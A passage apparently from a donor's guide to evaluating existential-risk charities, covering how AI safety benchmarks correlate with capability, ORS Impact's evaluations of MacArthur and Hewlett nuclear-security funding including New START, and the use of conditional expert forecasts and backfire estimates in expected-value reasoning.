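| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different groups alike | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31% |
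| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −88% |

The benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 68% with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table are hard to distinguish from another test of ability. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they studied.

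If a charity's technique raises a model's score on ETHICS, the charity may have added little, because the next, larger model would probably have scored higher anyway. The problems at the bottom of the table are more promising for a charity because they got worse as models improved. Even keeping the sycophancy score steady from one generation to the next would be an achievement. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

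A simple precaution is to test the same model with and without the charity's technique, so that differences in general ability can't explain the result. Ren and colleagues doubt that the field will keep to a norm like this, because researchers have dropped similar ones before. A donor funding the research can still require the comparison.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found further problems in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the way a benchmark scored answers predicted its rankings better than what it was meant to measure. In one popular test of bias, models read that Maria and John went to the gym together and have to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might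 choose John because it is sexist or because it reasons badly, and the test's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. That score is often the only figure for bias that companies report when they release a model.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar trouble with tests for AI agents. In one benchmark, a model reads records of agents' actions and identifies the unsafe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, better than five of the 21 models tested. It would catch every unsafe record, and about 53% of its answers would be right because 53% of the records were unsafe. The scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognising safe records.

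The choice of benchmark can also reverse a model's safety ranking. Of 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest at avoiding harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records, getting only 4% of them right. A company could truthfully advertise it as the safest of the 18 by reporting only the first result.

The benchmark of harmful tasks agreed fairly well with a separate test of whether models comply with prompts designed to get round their safeguards. This agreement supports the narrow claim that both measure whether a model will help with something harmful, but it doesn't show that the model is safe in general. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and called for developers to be clearer about what their tests can and can't measure, and to connect the results with events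 in the world.

### Ranking the evidence

A result's value as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the work lowers the risk than if it doesn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio that a donor can use to update their estimate. The probabilities below are rough guesses, and the last column assumes the donor starts with a 50% estimate that the work lowers the risk.

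| Result | If the work lowers the risk | If it doesn't | Ratio | Donor's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA companies refuse most realistic test orders | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Leading laboratories abandon mirror-life projects | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| AI companies delay releases because of their policies | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Models score higher on safety benchmarks | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |

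Test orders come first because they put a company in nearly the same position as a real attacker would, and the company can fail. Most have failed so far, so the strongest evidence in the table is currently unfavorable. Mirror life has the shortest chain because preventing anyone from making the bacterium prevents the harm, but it is hard to know who might still make one. A delayed release is evidence that a policy had some effect, though the company might have delayed anyway. It also doesn't show whether the safeguards would work on a dangerous model, and in its October 2026 review METR put more weight on the models' limited abilities than on safeguards. Benchmark scores come last because they tend to rise anyway, though a fair comparison on the same model would rank higher.

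Papers, citations, trained staff and media coverage would be weaker evidence than any of these. If a charity has a 95% chance of publishing ten papers when its work lowers the risk and a 90% chance when it doesn't, ten papers should raise an undecided donor's probability that the work lowers the risk from 50% to about 51%. These counts also don't show whether the work raises or lowers the risk. A paper on making a virus more contagious might get hundreds of citations, some from scientists repeating the work. Trained staff might later build the technology that worries the donor, and journalists cover alarming claims whether or not they are true.

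The label "safety research" doesn't help much either. Ren and colleagues observe that people often treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it, and that grant applicants may describe capabilities work as safety work to please grantmakers. A charity's count of safety papers may therefore include some that mainly make AI more powerful.

A low count can still be informative. If a charity planned to train 50 inspectors and trained none, the later steps in its chain can't have worked. A citation can also be informative if it leads to someone who did something differently. If one DNA company changed its screening because of a paper, and then refused a test order it would previously have shipped, that is better evidence than 500 citations from other academics.

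## What evaluations of nuclear-risk funding could and could not show

Two large American foundations, Hewlett and MacArthur, hired the consultancy ORS Impact to look for evidence that their work against nuclear catastrophe made a difference. Hewlett funded the field from 2008 to 2014, and MacArthur was its largest funder in the second half of the 2010s. Few other funders have done anything similar. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) calls comprehensive evaluations of philanthropic funding "remarkably scarce".

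### MacArthur's plan

MacArthur's Nuclear Challenges programme made 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million. ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020) sets out the programme's theory of change. Grantees would develop policy ideas, keep people from rival countries talking, and strengthen the field's expertise. Officials would then understand nuclear dangers better and become more willing to act. By 2025 this would help to stabilise the nuclear regime, meaning the treaties, institutions and habits through which countries control nuclear weapons. By 2030 a stable regime would let governments negotiate an agreement to stop making highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear bombs, and to get rid of existing stocks.

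The MacArthur Foundation says ORS tried to answer whether progress so far indicated that the programme would probably reach its goals for 2025 and 2030, whether the theory of change was valid and adequate, and whether outside events still offered openings. ORS did not have to find out whether nuclear war had become less likely.

ORS relied mainly on interviews. It conducted 146, according to an annex on methods (MacArthur Foundation, 2021): 87 with grantees, 14 with fellows MacArthur had funded to work in Congress, 21 with American and European officials, and 24 with other experts. So 69% of the interviews were with people MacArthur had supported. According to the annex, grantees and fellows might overstate their influence to keep receiving funding. ORS found most of the officials through grantees, who could decline to suggest anyone, and it interviewed no officials from non-Western countries.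 MacArthur's staff reviewed the interview questions and helped choose the interviewees.

ORS also used evidence that grantees couldn't influence as easily, including posts from more than 700 Twitter accounts belonging to members and committees of Congress. The number of members who regularly discussed nuclear issues online rose from 17 in 2016 to 27 in 2019. Most of the 27 took positions at odds with the regime MacArthur wanted to protect, so the increase was not in itself a sign of success.

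Voting records were harder to interpret. Senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the latest Senate, but a senator who wants a nuclear fellow probably already cares about the subject. ORS raised the same doubt about resolutions in the House.

### Slowing a decline

ORS sorted gains into three grades, which it credits to Liz Ruedy. A palliative gain makes a decline less bad, a stabilising gain keeps things from getting worse, and a transformative gain turns the trend towards improvement. When the United States was about to abandon the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, MacArthur's grantees tried to keep European governments committed to it. One grantee described the aim in palliative terms, telling ORS that "a slow death" of the deal was better than a quick one.

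The grades show the trend, but how much the work reduced risk depends on what would have happened without it. In this invented example, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.1% a year when the work begins.

| Grade | Yearly risk later, without the work | Yearly risk later, with the work | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative | 20 basis points | 15 basis points | 5 basis points |
| Stabilising | 20 basis points | 10 basis points | 10 basis points |
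| Transformative | 8 basis points | 7 basis points | 1 basis point |

The palliative work achieves five times as much as the transformative work, even though the world gets more dangerous during the palliative work. In the last row, the world was improving regardless of the work.

ORS judged that most of the progress on the nuclear regime was palliative. MacArthur had expected this after Donald Trump's election in 2016 and had moved money towards protecting the regime, but it kept its goals for 2025 and 2030, which palliative work could hardly have met.

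### Four policy changes

ORS gave four clear examples of grantees contributing to a policy in a particular country.

The best-documented case is an unfinished plant in South Carolina that would have turned plutonium from the weapons programme into reactor fuel. Grantees argued for years that the plant was dangerous and that there were better ways to dispose of the plutonium. In 2017 Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction, and the project ended in 2018. Congress also began funding research into running naval reactors on low-enriched uranium, which is less likely to end up in a bomb, with $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. Japan's government said for the first time that it needed to reduce its plutonium stockpile, and its atomic energy commission adopted some of a grantee's recommendations. In Finland, a grantee helped the nuclear regulator test a tamper-resistant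 record of waste stored deep underground.

Officials confirmed the grantees' influence in the American and Japanese cases. That is much better evidence than the grantees' own word, but it doesn't show that the decisions would have been different without them. The projected cost of the South Carolina plant had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, and that increase alone might have led the government to cancel it. An evaluator could have looked at other Department of Energy projects that went as far over budget but that nobody campaigned against. If the government had cancelled most of those too, the grantees probably had little effect on the decision.

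The effect on nuclear risk is even less clear. The plutonium still needed disposal after the plant closed. Congress then funded producing plutonium cores for bombs at the same site, which ORS said would run counter to the programme's goal. If the closure made that easier, the programme's success partly backfired. ORS reported the new plan but didn't investigate whether the closure had contributed to it.

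### No line of sight

ORS used four measures of a stable regime: no new nuclear-armed countries, no large increase in the number of weapons, little erosion of treaties, and policymakers who considered the regime stable. The regime met only the first two, and ORS couldn't link either result to the grants. The United States had left the Iran deal and two treaties, one banning intermediate-range missiles and the other allowing observation flights over military sites. ORS concluded that the regime was considerably weaker than when the programme began, and found no evidence that it was becoming stable enough for the later steps.

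World stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium hardly changed between 2015 and 2019. The estimated uranium stock fell from 1,370 to 1,315 tonnes, but each estimate could be wrong by about 130 tonnes. The plutonium stock rose from 505 to 520 tonnes. ORS attributed the fall in uranium mainly to American and Russian disposal of surplus stocks, and did not find that MacArthur's grants had contributed to the changes in world totals.

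The evaluation therefore found no clear path to the goals for 2025 or 2030. It did find good evidence that grantees had produced credible ideas, officials had listened, and conversations between rival countries had continued. These were early steps toward the goals, but officials' interest had not led to government decisions.

ORS considered several explanations. Politics might have been too hostile, its own data might have missed something, or the theory of change might have had gaps. A funder might wait out a hostile government but would need to fix gaps in its theory of change. There was some evidence of such gaps. Grantees mostly talked to mid-level officials, while presidents and ministers made many of the important decisions. Several grantees also told ORS they had known little about MacArthur's strategy when they received their grants.

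This negative finding is the most convincing part of the evaluation. Most of the people ORS interviewed had reasons to report success, so their bias can't easily explain why ORS found so little success in the later steps.

### How MacArthur could claim success and leave

According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, ORS found that grantees had "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons", but saw no clear path to achieving the programme's goals. In early 2021, three MacArthur staff members, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, wrote in *Impactful grantees and political conditions* that grantees were having a deep impact on the nuclear field, and that the Trump administration's actions had "made it impossible to reduce nuclear risk in recent years".

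Evaluators can say without contradiction that grantees had a significant impact towards reducing nuclear risk and that the risk was impossible to reduce, if the two claims use different comparisons. The risk may have been higher in 2020 than in 2015, but lower than it would have been without the grantees.

That reading needs an estimate of what would have happened without the grants, and ORS did not make one. ORS concluded only that the grants had made short-term progress and had a palliative effect on the regime. MacArthur could reasonably hope that this had lowered the risk, but it went beyond the evidence by presenting a reduction in risk as an ORS finding.

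Ending the programme was consistent with either view of the risk. Nuclear Challenges was one of MacArthur's "Big Bets", time-limited programmes that aim for transformative change. A programme that slows a decline does not achieve that, even if it is an excellent use of money. Chang and colleagues expected Joe Biden's presidency to help, but probably not enough to reach the programme's goals in the time MacArthur had allowed.

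A donor thinking of supporting one of the grantees should therefore not read much into MacArthur's departure. The MacArthur Foundation warns that treating the evaluation as a verdict on the whole field or on grantees' work in general would be a misuse of it. Onderco attributes both foundations' exits to a lack of measurable progress on policy, but a group that only slows a decline will show little measurable progress even if it does its work well.

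### Hewlett and the New START treaty

Hewlett's Nuclear Security Initiative was smaller, with 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) drew on 720 reports by grantees and Hewlett's programme officers and on interviews with 35 people: 15 grantees, seven advisers or Hewlett staff, four other funders, and nine experts and other leading figures in the field. Programme officers judged that more than 80% of grants had met their targets. ORS wasn't sure how candid the grantees' reports were, because admitting failure could put future funding at risk.

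ORS examined where and how Hewlett's money had made a difference and where meaningful progress had occurred, but it declined to call the initiative a success or a failure. It argued that policy work differs from a social programme with a fixed plan because advocates can't know in advance what will work, outside events can matter more than their efforts, and results may take decades.

Those are useful questions for a funder trying to improve, but they assume the money made a difference somewhere. ORS compared policy change to an iceberg, with treaties above the water and better relationships, skills and alliances below it. When grantees said their work on relations with China and within NATO had stalled, the interviewers questioned them further and learned of less visible progress, such as more shared language for discussing nuclear security.

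Progress of that kind can be real, but nearly any group that keeps working will have some to report. ORS recommended that funders set interim targets, which would help if funders also set dates by which visible results should appear. The interviewers could also have pressed just as hard for evidence of hidden harm.

Hewlett's most famous result was New START, a treaty that Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Two-thirds of the senators voting had to support the treaty for it to take effect. ORS credited Hewlett with helping nuclear groups to run a coordinated campaign instead of publishing separate reports, and called this a key factor in the treaty's adoption. Hewlett gave $3.3 million over the life of the initiative to the Ploughshares Fund, which coordinated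 the campaign.

ORS said that Hewlett was unlikely to have been the only cause, and its interviewees said that the treaty's passage was far from certain. But the people who credited the campaign were grantees, funders and advisers, many of whom had run it or paid for it. They are more believable because many didn't know that Hewlett had paid Ploughshares to coordinate the campaign, and so weren't praising the coordination to please Hewlett.

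The vote allows a more demanding test. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, when 65 would have been enough. With the same senators voting, the treaty would have failed only if at least seven supporters had switched sides. An evaluator could have looked for seven senators whom the campaign persuaded, using their staff's recollections and what the senators had said before the campaign reached them. Even if it persuaded fewer than seven, the campaign might still have made the margin larger or the vote earlier. An early vote was valuable because the next Senate had more Republicans and would have been harder to win over.

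Suppose there is a 10% chance that the treaty would have failed without the campaign, and that having it in force lowered existential risk by 0.2 basis points a year. Over its 15 years the campaign would have achieved

0.1 × 15 × 0.2 = 0.3 basis points

shared between all its funders. Both assumptions are guesses, and the evaluation gives no help with either of them.

### What became of New START

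In 2020, ORS reported that the prospects for renewing New START did not look good. The United States and Russia extended it for five years in 2021, soon after Biden took office. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), on-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023.

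New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States wanted a new and improved treaty instead. Trump wanted China included, and China refused. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

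Any protection the treaty gave while it was in force still counts after its end. But a charity that had claimed a permanent reduction in risk would have been wrong, and even a claim of 15 years may be too long. If most of the benefit came from inspections, it lasted about nine years, and the estimate above falls from 0.3 to 0.18 basis points.

New START's expiry also gives evaluators a chance to learn how much the treaty mattered. If both countries soon deploy far more than 1,550 warheads each, the treaty was probably holding them back. If they stay near the old limits for years, the treaty may have mostly set limits they would have kept anyway, though its inspections could still have prevented misunderstandings.

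### Contribution is not the same as a difference

Evaluators can use contribution analysis for cases like New START, where many people pushed for the same result and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. They write out the theory of change and check whether each step happened in the expected order. They then look for other explanations, such as an election, and judge whether the work was plausibly one of the causes. Where the account is weak, they look for more evidence and revise it. The British government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* lists theory-based methods, which include contribution analysis, separately from experimental and quasi-experimental methods, which compare groups with and without the work.

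ORS used much the same method for MacArthur. It started from the theory of change, compared accounts from different sources, and looked for plausible explanations that the evidence agreed on. It acknowledged that it was hard to isolate what any particular set of grants had contributed.

Even a perfect contribution analysis would not measure how much a campaign changed the chance of success, which a donor needs to know. Suppose one campaign raises a treaty's chance of passing from 90% to 95%, and another raises a different treaty's chance from 20% to 95%. Both treaties pass, and in each case politicians say the campaigners' briefings helped them. An evaluator could correctly conclude that both campaigns contributed, even though the second made 15 times as much difference. If each treaty would lower existential risk by two basis points, the campaigns' expected reductions in risk are 0.1 and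 1.5 basis points.

The method is more decisive when a step fails, for example if officials never received a charity's proposal. It can also show that few others could claim credit for a result. ORS's interviewees described a code of conduct for companies that export nuclear reactors as unique to Hewlett, which had funded the Carnegie Endowment's work on it. Hewlett has a stronger claim to credit for the code than for New START, but a voluntary code for reactor companies is less directly connected to preventing a nuclear war.

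### The closing programme

After the Big Bet, MacArthur spent about $30 million from 2021 to 2024 on a final programme to strengthen the nuclear field before it lost its largest remaining funder. The programme made 52 grants, according to the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on 62 interviews, 30 of them with non-grantees, which was a better balance than in 2020.

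The evaluators graded each part of the programme on a scale from "no progress" through "some progress" and "mixed progress" to "good progress". Bringing new people and organisations into the field earned "mixed progress". Research challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence and work on the dangers of expanding nuclear power to limit climate change each earned "some progress". Only support for established organisations earned "good progress", because all of them had taken steps to raise money and nearly half had found some funding to replace MacArthur's.

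These outcomes all concern the condition of the field, so even the highest grade in the evaluation would not show whether the work reduced or increased nuclear risk. Some of the gains may not last. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

### From policy to war

None of the three evaluations tested whether the policies that grantees wanted would make nuclear war less likely. MacArthur's theory of change assumed they would, and ORS counted actions that supported the regime as progress. The assumption may well be right, since treaties and inspections can reduce fear and mistakes. But a policy success reduces existential risk only if the assumption holds, and it is hard even to describe how the policies would lower the risk. *A disentanglement project for the nuclear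 security cause area* lists goals and possible interventions, but could not model how they would make nuclear catastrophe less likely.

ORS could have run a partial test. Some of the unofficial talks that MacArthur funded with Iranians and North Koreans conveyed messages and questions from the US government. An evaluator could have traced one message to the people who received it and asked whether it corrected a mistaken belief or changed a decision during a crisis. A few clear cases would connect dialogue to the danger of war much more directly than a count of meetings. Secrecy would make this difficult, though retired officials can sometimes talk more freely.

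The evaluators also did not search systematically for backfire, which was most needed for the research on deterrence. Deterrence theory holds that countries avoid nuclear war because they fear retaliation. Persuading governments to rely less on deterrence could prevent a nuclear war if deterrence is fragile and encourages dangerous threats, but it could lead to one if deterrence is the main thing keeping the peace. The 2024 evaluation measured whether grantees had built a network, started research and attracted interest, and those results would look the same in either case.

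Onderco's interviewees mostly worked in this field, so they had reason to be generous about its results. Yet Onderco concluded that the answer to whether the field had succeeded leans towards "not really" if success means directly reducing the risk that someone uses a nuclear weapon. Campaigners for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons were much happier with their results, but the treaty has not led any country to disarm. N Square, which Hewlett, MacArthur and other funders set up to bring new ideas into the field, says it never presumed to have the expertise for a "directly attributable impact" on proliferation or disarmament.

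ORS's findings for 2015 to 2020 support the view that charities and other civil society groups can at best slow a decline when powerful governments are moving away from their goals. Grantees used openings well, but ORS found no evidence that they could consistently create them or keep them from closing.

That does not make it true at all times. After the Cold War, foundations including MacArthur supported some of the work behind the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Experts had ideas ready when governments suddenly wanted them. If such an opening has a 10% chance of appearing each year, there is a 59% chance that none will appear during a five-year programme. An evaluator would then find only palliative gains, even for a group that was ready to achieve much more.

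## Using forecasts and explicit numbers

The evaluators of nuclear grants did not estimate how likely nuclear war would be with and without the policies that grantees wanted. Forecasting researchers ask experts for such numbers. Each expert gives the chance of a catastrophe if governments adopt a measure, then the chance if they don't. Both answers are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume some condition holds. Subtracting the first from the second gives the expert's estimate of how much the measure reduces risk, which is negative if the expert thinks the measure would increase it.

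### Forecasts with and without a measure

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, studied how large language models (LLMs) would change biological risk. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

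The forecast for safeguards used a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures would therefore remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, or about 89% of the increase that AI had caused.

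A donor to the DNA-screening charity can't simply use that 85. It covers both measures and assumes the law already exists. It also refers to a much smaller disaster than extinction. COVID-19 killed far more than 100,000 people without threatening humanity's survival.

A newer survey covers more dangers but defines the measures less precisely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective precautions. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. With mitigations, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%.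 According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warned against adding these figures up because the categories overlap. For the same reason, adding up the 24 improvements wouldn't show how much the mitigations would lower total risk.

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) came closer to a donor's question in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* by also asking what money would achieve. They surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The two most popular policies were a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and failsafe reviews, in which each of those states looks for ways an accident or false alarm could cause a launch.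 Participants also estimated how much more likely each policy would become if a nonprofit received $500 million to promote it.

| Policy and group | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million | Fall in risk if adopted | Expected effect of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network, experts | 15% | 25% | 85 basis points | 8.5 basis points |
| Crisis network, superforecasters | 10% | 18% | 10 basis points | 0.8 basis points |
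| Failsafe reviews, experts | 15% | 30% | 50 basis points | 7.5 basis points |
| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 7% | 10% | 10 basis points | 0.3 basis points |

The last column is rough because it multiplies medians. The experts' figures imply that the money would do more good than the superforecasters' figures imply, by a factor of about ten for the crisis network and 25 for the reviews. Both groups were forecasting 10 million deaths, not the end of humanity. If one such catastrophe in 100 led to extinction or permanent collapse, the experts' 8.5 basis points would become 0.085 basis points of existential risk. That one in 100 is a guess, and the result depends on it as much as on any of the forecasts.

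Surveys like this can also show disagreement about whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Eight percent of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would raise it. They argued that the change could slow the US response in a crisis and make its threat to retaliate less credible. Nobody thought a crisis network would raise the risk, though some participants expected governments to ignore it or use it to spread misinformation.

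A median can hide a minority that expects harm. Suppose 92 of 100 experts expect a policy to lower the risk by 10 basis points and the other eight expect it to raise it by 200. The median is a reduction of 10 basis points, but the average is an increase of 6.8. A donor should ask for the whole range of answers and read what the eight wrote to judge whether they know something the others don't or are wrong.

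### What these forecasts cannot check

People usually check a forecast by setting a deadline and waiting, but as Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)*, this doesn't work well when the forecast is of everyone's death. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives upwards. We can observe the smaller disasters, and we may learn something from them about the larger ones.

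Conditional forecasts have the further problem that only one of the two conditions comes true, so nobody can check the other forecast.

Even a perfectly accurate pair of conditional forecasts can mislead a donor. Suppose that a crisis network has no effect at all. Relations between nuclear powers are equally likely to be good or bad, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if they are good and 6% if they are bad. Governments on good terms set up the network 80% of the time, and hostile ones 20% of the time. The risk is then

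with the network: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%

without it: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%

The donor would credit a useless network with a reduction of 240 basis points, even though the network is only a sign of good relations. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasting. One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery decides whether governments adopt the measure. In the nuclear study, Williams and colleagues partly avoided the problem by telling participants to assume that work on each policy would begin immediately.

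The same flaw affects forecasts of risk at different speeds of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. A charity that campaigns for a slowdown can't claim that its success would reduce the risk by the full four percentage points. Progress might be slow because AI turns out to be hard to improve, and such a world could be safer than one in which powerful AI is easy to build but governments are holding it back.

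In a simulation, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), AI models forecast events in a simulated world, and researchers also run a copy of that world with one change, such as a government becoming a republic. In one pilot, Opus 4.5's forecasts got much worse when it had to account for such a change, but barely moved when the added condition made no difference. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones about a year earlier. A donor can get a conditional forecast from an AI system in minutes, but it may be less accurate than the system's other forecasts.

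Experiments can test some of the beliefs behind a forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some could use LLMs and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with LLMs to succeed, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%.

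The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's much stronger models would help a novice. But it does show how wrong the experts could be about a step in the chain, since they overestimated how much AI would help someone at the bench. The panel from the earlier study had made the opposite mistake about a different step. Most of its members thought AI wouldn't match top virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. These errors may partly cancel out, but a donor can't rely on that.

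Learning the trial's result changed opinions about the danger surprisingly little. Of the 65 people who took a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some of the 30 may have thought that novices contribute little to the risk, which would be a good reason to keep their forecast. Others may never have worked out how their forecast depended on what novices can do. The forecasts also varied widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of the original participants gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

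The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term forecasts from 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so a donor can't use past accuracy to choose between the experts' 5% chance of nuclear catastrophe and the superforecasters' 1%. Someone who predicts the next three years well may also still be wrong about the next 20.

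*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that forecasts of existential risk from AI are guesses that look like measurements, because no validated method produced them. The essay accepts forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel. Its main concern is that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on numbers they can't explain. Donors spending their own money don't have to meet such a high standard. They have to choose a charity anyway, and even if they avoid numbers, they will still rely on guesses about how likely it is to do good. But the essay is right that a probability isn't credible on its own, so donors should give more weight to the reasons behind a forecast than to the number.

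*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a way to improve the guesses. Experts investigate a question, discuss it and then make estimates, which the organisers combine. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, to reduce overconfidence. This takes time and money, and participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few experts know both AI and the hazard in question.

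### Adding harm to the DNA example

A donor can combine forecasts, test results and some guesses in one calculation. After allowing for rivals, the DNA-screening charity had a 1.2% chance of lowering existential risk by 10 basis points, which is an expected reduction of 0.12 basis points. If there is also a 1% chance that the work backfires, for example because DNA companies dismiss the staff who check their customers, then nothing changes in the remaining 97.8% of cases. The table shows how the total depends on how bad the backfire would be.

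| Rise in risk if the work backfires | Expected harm | Total risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 basis points | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| 12 basis points | 0.12 | 0 |
| 20 basis points | 0.20 | −0.08 |

The donor may have spent months studying the benefit by sending test orders, hiring attackers and looking for rivals. But nobody has studied the size of the backfire, which determines whether the charity does good or harm. Further work on the benefit may not help much, because even proof that the software works would only double the benefit to 0.24. If the backfire could be anything from 5 to 50 basis points, the donor still wouldn't know whether the charity does more good than harm.

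The difficulty remains if the donor averages over the possibilities. If backfires of 5, 12 and 20 basis points are equally likely, the average is 12.3 and the charity's net effect is very slightly negative. If the donor gives a 90% chance to a backfire of 5 basis points and a 10% chance to one of 100, the average is 14.5 and the charity does net harm. The answer then depends almost entirely on an unlikely case that the donor probably spent only a few seconds estimating.

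It is often easier to find the point at which harm would cancel the benefit and then judge whether the actual harm is above or below it. Here they cancel when the chance of a backfire times the resulting rise in risk equals 0.12 basis points. A 1% chance would require a rise of 12 basis points, and a 3% chance would require a rise of only four. The donor can then look for an upper limit on the rise. If customer checks at all DNA companies now keep existential risk 15 basis points lower than it would otherwise be, losing all of them would add at most 15 basis points. With a 1% chance of that, the net benefit can't be lower than −0.03 basis points. Interviewing one company about what its checks catch might narrow the range more than another year of testing software.

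### Multiplying an uncertain sign by an uncertain scale

The researcher Carl Shulman suggested a way to include harm when he gave feedback on Kaas's essay, whose own model allowed only for success or no effect. Shulman's idea was to multiply two uncertain numbers:

effect = sign × scale

The first number can be positive or negative because it reflects uncertainty about whether the charity mostly helps or mostly harms. Shulman proposed a normal distribution (a bell curve) for it, either centred on zero or with a substantial part below zero. The second number is always positive and measures how much the charity affects the world. Its distribution has a thick tail, so most charities have small effects and a few have enormous ones.

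If the two numbers are independent, the average effect is the product of their averages. Suppose the first has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, which means a 54% chance that the charity does good. If the average scale is 7 basis points, the expected risk reduction is 0.7 basis points. If the first average is −0.1 instead, the chance of doing good is 46%, and risk is expected to increase by 0.7 basis points. A small change of opinion about the sign therefore turns an excellent charity into a dangerous one, and a larger scale makes the swing larger. If the first average is exactly zero, the expected effect is zero at any scale. A donor with no grounds for choosing between 0.1 and −0.1 faces what philosophers call cluelessness.

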